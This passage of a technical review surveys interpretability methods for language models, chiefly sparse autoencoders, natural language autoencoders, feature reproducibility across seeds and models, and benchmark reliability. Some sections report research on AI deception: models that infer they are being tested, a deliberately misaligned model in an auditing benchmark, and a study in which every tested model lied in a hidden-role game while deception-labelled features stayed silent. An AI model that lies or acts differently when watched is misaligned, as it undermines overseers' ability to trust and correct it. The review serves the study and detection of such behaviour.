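A fair test would compare the method with simpler measures to see whether they do just as well. The number of questions in a benchmark may partly predict its redundancy, but the team shows that it can't be the whole explanation, because a benchmark of 26,529 questions had relatively low redundancy. Standard measures of text similarity could also compare the questions in two benchmarks. The team doesn't report how its method compares with either measure. Its results make a reasonable case for trying the method, especially for a group that already has the dictionaries, but they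 don't show whether the method needs an SAE.

### Natural language autoencoders

The most direct new competitor for discovery work came from Anthropic in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with a written description of the model's activations. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also co-led the study of SAE probing.

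A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(\mathbf{z}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{z} \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

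Here **h** is the activation, AV is the model that writes the description **z**, and AR is the model that rebuilds the activation from **z**. AV and AR both start as copies of the model under study, and the team first trains them on summaries of text so that the descriptions are readable English from the start. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labels for the concept it finds. But it describes the concept in text, so researchers don't have to work out what a feature means from a page of examples, and the description isn't limited to a fixed set of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts these descriptions with the output of SAEs and attribution graphs, which is still complex and needs interpreting.

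Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. NLAs also picked up signs that the model had inferred it was being tested, even when its output didn't mention this. According to Noqta, they flagged this in about 16% of tests involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

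In an auditing benchmark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the data that had caused the misalignment. Noqta puts their success rate at 12–15%, against under 3% for the baselines, so they still failed most of the time.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can contain made-up details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims are more likely to be true if they appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They also tested descriptions by editing them. In one poem, Claude seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt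 an activation from each version, and steered Claude with the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

If NLAs prove reliable, they will replace dictionaries for much of the exploratory work where the case for dictionaries is strongest. They are less suited to jobs that need an exact measurement. An SAE gives the same feature strengths every time it runs on the same activation, and it takes little compute to run on many tokens. An NLA writes a paragraph for each activation, and because it samples its words at random, two runs can give different paragraphs. An attribution graph also needs separate units with measurable links between them, which a paragraph doesn't provide.

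Training an NLA involves two large language models and reinforcement learning, so outsiders may depend even more on shared copies. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models and worked with Neuronpedia on a site where people can try them. It hasn't dropped SAEs, and a month later it published its fellows' work on a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE.

### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

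In two essays in October and November 2026, Goodfire, a company that has published its own SAEs, questioned whether models need a dictionary at all. This is one company's working hypothesis, and much of the evidence is preliminary.

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for this. According to the paper, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have one job with offshoots that developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might think its job was arbitrary.

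Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the positive and negative extremes of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Better tools, newer models or a more generous definition of "one job" could explain the difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on that definition and on how many weak activations one counts.

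Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model relies mainly on a small share of these neurons for any given token. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

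That last figure is less impressive because a dictionary with near-random directions scored 88% on a similar measure in the random-dictionary tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. In one, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which restored 73% of the restorable performance. Their agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These tests are more convincing, although they mostly concern strong activations.

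Other studies comparing neurons with SAE features have had mixed results. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that public SAEs for GPT-2 Small were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts, but in 2025 Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features were more specific to one concept than neurons were. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons they needed in Pythia-70M, but Pythia-70M is tiny, and Goodfire's claim is mainly about modern models. The best test would compare neurons with a published dictionary on the same task and model, using equally good descriptions of both.

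If Goodfire is right, the case for transcoders would weaken the most, because they approximate the same MLP blocks that contain the neurons. Using neurons directly introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't require choosing a width or sparsity level. Dictionaries for the residual stream would be less affected, because the residual stream carries the combined output of many neurons and attention heads.

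Researchers would still need descriptions of millions of neurons, which are worth sharing for the same reason as feature labels. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia added neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations.

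## Do shared dictionaries make interpretability results easier to reproduce?

Shared dictionaries make it much easier to rerun a study, because anyone can look up the same numbered feature and test it. Rerunning a study this way doesn't show that the feature would reappear if someone retrained the dictionary, and many features wouldn't. In one test on Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. A flaw in a published dictionary can also affect everyone who uses it, although outsiders can't find such flaws unless the dictionary is published.

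### What a public dictionary settles

Neuronpedia has a cat feature, number 11195 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A second researcher can download the same weights, run the same sentences through the model and get the same feature strengths, apart from rounding differences. If the strengths differ by more than that, one of the two researchers has probably made a mistake. The number identifies the feature only when given with the model, layer, site, width and sparsity level, because feature 11195 in any other dictionary is an unrelated direction.

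A tougher test is to train a new dictionary on the same layer and see whether it also contains a cat feature. If it doesn't, the original feature may be partly an accident of training. Researchers can also look for the same result without a dictionary, using a probe, a difference of averages or an experiment on the model's behaviour, which guards against mistakes that all dictionaries share. In the gender-bias experiment with SHIFT, for example, deleting gendered words from the biographies also removed the bias.

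### Matching features across training runs

Features have no natural order, so feature 1 in one run has nothing to do with feature 1 in another. Researchers compare the directions instead, usually by cosine similarity. For two directions of length one, this is the sum of the products of their numbers:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n$$

Identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0. The table compares two toy runs with two features each.

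| | Run 2, feature 1: (0, 1, 0) | Run 2, feature 2: (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature 1: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.96 |
| Run 1, feature 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Several studies count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. By that rule, only the first of run 1's two features recurs in run 2, under a different number, so the runs share half of their features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a stricter version. They paired features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. All the runs used the same data in the same order.

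Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when dictionaries had more features or used more of them per token, and rose with longer training.

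Many of the unmatched features made sense. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using only its label could tell which passages activated it about 87% of the time. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated label. So a single run probably misses real patterns that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

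Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so users can't tell from that suite which features depend on the seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They picked one as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the others. Roughly half of the features had a match in at least 95% of them, and a tenth had a match in at most 5%.

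These rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably because the dictionaries are narrower and the test compares only decoder directions. A sharing rate is hard to interpret without knowing the dictionary width, the SAE design and the matching rule.

The unstable features matter less to the model, at least on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

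Features that change from one training run to the next may still span a stable space. Suppose that one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction from the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any from the second, so no feature recurs. But combining the directions in either set can produce any list of three numbers, if their strengths can be negative, so both sets span the same space.

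Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. The directions of the unstable features in one run closely approximated the space that they covered in another. That alone is modest evidence, because the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two spaces that large overlap a good deal by chance. It is more convincing that a classifier trained to identify unstable features from their directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. When the team planted features in a small artificial dataset, SAEs recovered the ordinary ones almost every time, but features crowded into two dimensions recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

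Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about what training can achieve. In *Position*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, they argue that developers should report consistency for every new kind of SAE. On Pythia-160M, they matched features from different runs of a TopK SAE and found an average similarity of 0.80, using the training settings that gave the highest consistency. This figure measures how similar the matched features were, not what share of features recurred.

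Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.96 for features active on more than about 27,000 tokens in a million, and 0.51 for those active on fewer than three. This is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare. Song and colleagues also found evidence for matching features by direction. A language model compared the automatic labels of paired features and rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 when the directions had a similarity above 0.58, and 1.7 when it was below about 0.11.

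The studies differ on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues, comparing designs on GPT-2, also found ReLU more stable, but with worse reconstruction.

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
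|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Rare features may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues found that their ReLU dictionary had many features that were rarely active, which lowered its average.

More training doesn't eliminate unstable features. In the TopK setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A more promising approach is to train several dictionaries, pool their features, keep those that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. On GPT-2, this produced more stable dictionaries with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A developer could do the same before publishing a suite, though this would take several times as much compute.

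### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) of the University of Chicago found that the features several models depended on most were among those that varied with the training seed. They ranked features by how much worse a model predicted the next token when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

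The cause is that early MLP blocks in language models write very large values into a few dimensions of the activation on a few tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads can attend to when they have no useful information to fetch. The values are so large that most of the variance in a layer can lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

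An SAE has to rebuild PC1 accurately, because errors there are costly, but a TopK SAE can do so in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is (100, 0, 0) and PC1 is the first number. One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and a strength of 100 would be enough. Two features that point partly sideways also work if their sideways parts cancel:

| Run | Directions | Strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
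| 1 | (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0) | 100 each | (100, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) | 100 each | (100, 0, 0) |

Both runs are exactly right, but features from run 1 have a similarity of only 0.25 with features from run 2, so none recur. Setting the first feature of run 1 to zero leaves an activation of (50, −87, 0), which contains a large sideways signal that was never in the model. The model's predictions get much worse, so the feature ranks as important.

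Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its working features. To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

The table shows how often features recurred in another run. The last two columns apply the two repairs that Delisle and Tan propose.

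| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, tiles excluded | Top 50, retrained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

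In the Gemma results, the most important features recurred more often than average, even without a repair. This is good news for safety research, much of which uses Gemma 2. However, Delisle and Tan trained these dictionaries themselves, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, while Gemma Scope used billions of tokens and a different SAE design. The same test can't be run on Gemma Scope because it has only one seed.

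The result also depends on how importance is measured. Setting a feature to zero is a drastic change on a token where it is normally very strong. When the researchers instead replaced each non-zero strength with another value from the feature's usual range, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any repair. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so the problem isn't just a side effect of using zero.

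### Repairing the dictionary

The more complete fix removes PC1 from the activations before training and adds it back to the SAE's output afterwards, so the SAE's features only have to represent everything else. This made the top features more reproducible. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model tested, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 5% or less in the others. The new SAE uses one extra number per token for PC1, but this explains little of the improvement in Qwen.

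Users of an existing dictionary can avoid retraining by excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of the working features in the models that Delisle and Tan tested.

Another solution is to penalise the total strength of the features. In the toy example, the two sideways features have a total strength of 200 and the single aligned feature has 100. TopK does not account for this difference, but an L1 penalty favours the aligned feature. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This fits the earlier finding that ReLU SAEs, which have this penalty, are more stable.

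The better ranking also helped with a practical task. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each top 50 and copied their strengths from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After excluding tiles, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. The success rates were almost the same when the researchers swapped in the matching features from another run, so the finding held after retraining in this small task.

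Neither fix makes the whole dictionary reproducible, because about a third to a half of all features still had no match in another run.

### An audit of the published suites

Massive activations also distort the usual score for reconstruction. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

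An SAE usually rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. The error on everything else is then larger than the reported error by a factor of about

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor should be about 893. Delisle and Tan measured 891.5. Their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

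They then ran the same check on published dictionaries. The table gives one middle-layer dictionary from each suite.

| Dictionary | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B, layer 18, all tokens | 0.23 | 20.8 | 92 |
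| The same, without extreme activations | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.02 |

Llama Scope does well, but the test left out the start token, where most of Llama's massive activations occur. The first Gemma Scope has a median ratio of about 1.05, although the ratio reaches 1.56 in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. The median is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, where the audit covered only the 1B model. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionary in the table is much better than the one from the first suite on total FVU, the usual score, but slightly worse outside PC1. Neither comparison shows which suite is better, because the two dictionaries belong to different models and use different numbers of active features, but the reversal shows how misleading total FVU can be.

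Qwen-Scope's high ratios at the early and middle layers result from how its dictionaries were trained. The Qwen team removed extreme activations before training, so the dictionaries never learned to reconstruct them. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the ratio at those layers fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The dictionaries therefore work normally on ordinary tokens, but a user who runs them on every token will get bad reconstructions on a few. This problem is hard to detect from the total score, which at layer 18 looks better with the extreme activations included than without them.

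Everyone who downloads a suite gets its weaknesses too, and studies that use the same dictionary aren't independent checks on it. But the audit was possible only because the weights were public, which let two university researchers test the work of Google DeepMind, Fudan University and the Qwen team, explain a misleading result and offer a repair that needs almost no extra resources. They have also published their own code and dictionaries, so others can check the audit.

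### SAEBench and its critics

Better benchmarks might catch such problems earlier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard set of tests and has eight measures. These include reconstruction, how well labels predict a feature's activity, whether a few features can detect a known concept, and whether changing one concept leaves others unchanged. The team released more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for comparison and put the results on Neuronpedia.

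The main finding was that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the first groups have to rebuild the activation on their own, did slightly worse on the traditional scores but best on five of the eight measures.

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's co-authors, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). SCR, which is based on SHIFT, measures whether removing a few features takes the bias out of a classifier. TPP checks whether removing the features for one class, such as a profession, harms only the probe for that class. Both scores sometimes fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is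 better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, worse SAEs got higher SCR scores when the test removed many features.

Both measures were among the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs. The other three still do, so the result is weaker but doesn't collapse.

Chanin also ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The 3.93 is the t-value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs, 2.78, multiplied by √2 because both scores are noisy.

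| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, removing 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, one dictionary would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be informative. Kantamneni and colleagues' probing test, which uses 113 datasets, was the most reliable.

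Training seeds add more noise. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, the top-scoring design on several tests was different for every seed. A developer who tests each design once could easily publish the one that scored best by chance. SAEBench can distinguish very different designs, but most of its tests can't reliably show whether a small change helps.

### Training data that nobody else has

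Outsiders couldn't rebuild most of the large suites even with the right code and seed. Google DeepMind trained both Gemma Scope suites on text that it hasn't released, and the Qwen team used in-house data. Llama Scope is an exception, because its training text is public.

Retraining a Gemma Scope dictionary on public text changes both the seed and the data, which makes a failed replication hard to interpret. If a feature disappears, it may have depended on the seed, or the new text may contain too few examples of the concept. Paulo and Belrose kept the data fixed, so only the seed could explain the differences they found.

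Small omissions also make results harder to reproduce. The Qwen team didn't publish its cutoff for extreme activations, so Delisle and Tan had to try three. The choice made no difference at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, the loosest cutoff removed nothing and left a ratio of 4, while the other two lowered it to 1.1.

Gemma Scope 2 provides a partial solution by including repeat runs from different seeds, which users can compare without the private text. Song and colleagues argue that consistency across runs is especially valuable when the data is private, because a feature that keeps appearing is more likely to come from the data than from one run's starting point. But Google DeepMind provides repeat runs for only some settings, so users of the other dictionaries have to train their own for comparison.

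### Labels that mislead

Two researchers who test the same feature can make the same mistake about it if both trust its label. Some labels are too vague, and others describe most of what a feature does but leave out the exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which is active on 95% of them but misses the rest because other features activate on those words instead.

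A high score for a feature's label doesn't show that the feature is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the feature labels could still score well even though few of the features recurred across seeds.

The best-known warning for safety work comes from *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which some players must hide which side they are on. Each model read an invented transcript that made it the secret leader of one side, and the other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, though some were tested only twice.

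DeLeeuw and colleagues then checked Gemma Scope features labeled as related to deception. The features for betrayal (number 14971), manipulation (6442), political falsehoods (1741) and misinformation in the news (10248) stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only feature 5665, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

Steering did no better. The researchers used Goodfire's dictionary to adjust more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. With the same method, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by suppressing a banana feature.

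The labels may accurately describe the text that activates these features. A feature for "misinformation in news contexts" could respond to articles about fake news. A model that falsely claims to be on the Snails' side isn't writing about deception, so there is no reason to expect the feature to activate. Lying is also a normal move in this game, and the model may not represent it as dishonest. The study is good evidence that a monitor shouldn't rely on features just because their labels mention deception. It is much weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain nothing that tracks lying, since the team searched by label and Goodfire's dictionary covers a single layer.

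In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading. They compared the feature strengths when it made the trade with those when it refused, and the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The features that differed most in a smaller Llama model had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the difference may come from the wording of a trade order rather than anything ethical. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features would also differ by chance. Testing on new prompts would help settle both points.

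Anyone can still look up the Gemma Scope features from the first experiment and test them on new lies. The steering experiment is harder to repeat now that Goodfire's interface is deprecated, because it requires downloading the weights and having enough hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Checks to run before relying on a feature

A careful user can run most of these checks on a single layer without much computing:

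- Record the exact dictionary, the feature number, the text and how the tokenizer was set up. In Gemma 2 2B, leaving out the start token cut PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 9%.
- Read examples from the feature's whole range of strengths, then write new ones that should and shouldn't activate it. For a monitor, include cases where the model does the thing in question without naming it.
- Measure PC1's share of the variance. If it is large, report the reconstruction error outside PC1 and leave features aligned with PC1 out of any ranking by importance.
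- Find out which tokens the developer excluded from training, and exclude the same ones or report them separately.
- Look for the feature in a dictionary with a different seed, using a similarity of about 0.7 as the threshold. If there isn't one, train a second dictionary for that layer. If the feature has no match, check whether the experiment still works with the new dictionary's own features.
- Run the same experiment on random features that are active about as often. When comparing dictionaries, use several training seeds and ignore differences smaller than the benchmark's noise.
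- Try to get the main result without a dictionary, for instance with a probe or the average difference between two sets of prompts, and test it on examples that played no part in choosing the feature.

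## Do the same features appear in different models?

Many common features recur in different language models, and a base model's dictionary usually works on its chat version with little or no extra training. Researchers first have to learn a translation between models that were trained separately, and some features are lost in it. There is less evidence that two models use matching features in the same way, and some features that matter for safety have been found in only one of the models compared.

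### Why a dictionary can't simply be moved

The first obstacle to comparing features across models is that their activations can differ in size. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and one in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a dictionary for one model can't take the other's activations as input.

Even when the sizes match, two models may represent the same concept with different directions. Training starts from random weights, and nothing determines in advance which direction will represent which concept. Suppose model A represents cats as (1, 0) and legal prose as (0, 1), while model B represents cats as (0, 1) and legal prose as (−1, 0). Model A's dictionary would misclassify model B's cat activations as legal prose. If model B's activations were also ten times larger, the dictionary's thresholds would be wrong too.

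Three kinds of similarity could still carry over:

- **A concept.** Both models have a feature for the same thing. The evidence would be two features that respond to the same passages, including passages that nobody used to match them.
- **A geometric pattern.** The features have the same arrangement relative to one another, as in the toy example, where the two directions are at right angles in both models. The evidence would be distances between features that agree across models much better than they do for random pairings.
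- **A mechanism.** Both models use the feature in the same way to produce an answer. This takes an experiment, because suppressing or strengthening the feature should change both models' outputs alike.

### From a base model to its chat version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the activations keep their size and usually most of their orientation. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how well dictionaries trained on one model work on the other. They trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral 7B and another on the chat version, each with about 131,000 features for the residual stream at layer 16. They ran both dictionaries on both models using general text, and excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

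| Dictionary | Model | Active features per token | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |

The base model's dictionary worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary, measured by loss (the error in predicting the next token). However, it used more features and explained less of the variance. The chat model's dictionary transferred clearly less well to the base model.

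The results were similar for a small Qwen model, but transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has unusually different weights from its base version. In Mistral's chat version, nearly all of the very large activations were on start-of-text and newline tokens, and including them cut the variance that the base dictionary explained to 32%. Kissane and colleagues raised this to 65% by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens, less than 1% of the original 800 million.

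They also tested the dictionaries on the chat model's replies to about 50 instructions. The base dictionary raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the chat dictionary raised it to 0.46. So the base dictionary transferred well, but neither dictionary was very accurate on the text that chat models are built to write. Both still recover over 97% of the model's performance by the usual summary score, because that score compares them with setting the whole layer to zero, which raises the loss to 12.92.

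Lieberum and colleagues made a similar comparison for Gemma 2 9B. They trained dictionaries on the chat version using the same kind of documents as before, wrapped in the model's chat format. They had the chat model write 1,024 replies and rebuilt the activations with both the base and chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries increased the loss only slightly more than the chat ones did, but the gap in FVU was larger.

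Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. If a new feature accounts for 10% of the variance and the base dictionary misses it completely, FVU rises by 0.10 regardless of what the feature does, but the loss hardly changes when the feature rarely affects the next token.

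The FVU result may be the more important warning for safety work, because loss is averaged over all tokens and a feature that determines whether a reply begins with a refusal may matter for only a few of them. Still, Yeo and colleagues found working refusal features in two chat models using dictionaries from base models, so base dictionaries can capture at least some of what chat training brings out.

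Both comparisons may also make the base dictionaries look better than they are, because the chat dictionaries they nearly matched were trained on documents, with few real conversations. When Smith and colleagues trained Gemma Scope dictionaries further on conversations, the harmful-intent probes built on them improved, so the original dictionaries were missing something useful for detecting harmful intent.

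### What reasoning training changes

A crosscoder can compare a model with its fine-tuned version more directly. Here it rebuilds the activations of both models from one set of feature strengths, giving each feature a separate direction in each model. The lengths of these directions show which model uses the feature:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_k^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

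A feature with a length of 1 in both models has a share of 0.5. One with a length of 0.1 in the base model and 1.9 in the tuned model has a share of 0.95, so it is nearly exclusive to the tuned model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* to compare two ways of training a model to reason. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching correct answers. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same data.

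Most features had shares near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes and largely preserved the base model's features. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 26% to 68% but left the score on a common-sense benchmark at about 20%. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score to 77% and the common-sense score to 50%.

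Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were stronger in the reinforcement-trained model on questions that only that model answered correctly, and kept those that appeared across all the tasks. Disabling these features made the reinforcement-trained model worse on other tasks, and amplifying them made the base model better. This is evidence about mechanisms and suggests that the base model could already use the features.

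*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by steering base models towards the behaviour of reasoning models. When the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning, steering about 5–12% of the base model's tokens closed most of the performance gap. Models that had learned from another model's solutions seemed to have acquired new mechanisms as well. If both papers are right, a base model's dictionary should fit a reinforcement-trained model better than it fits a model trained on another model's reasoning.

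Even when two models both have published dictionaries, their features can't always be compared directly. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The two dictionaries had learned different directions, so the paper couldn't compare them feature by feature and instead compared the overall importance of different parts of the models.

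Crosscoders can mislead as well. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found concepts with no direction in the base model. Some of these apparently new features may be side effects of the sparsity penalty, so they replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

### Matching features between separately trained models

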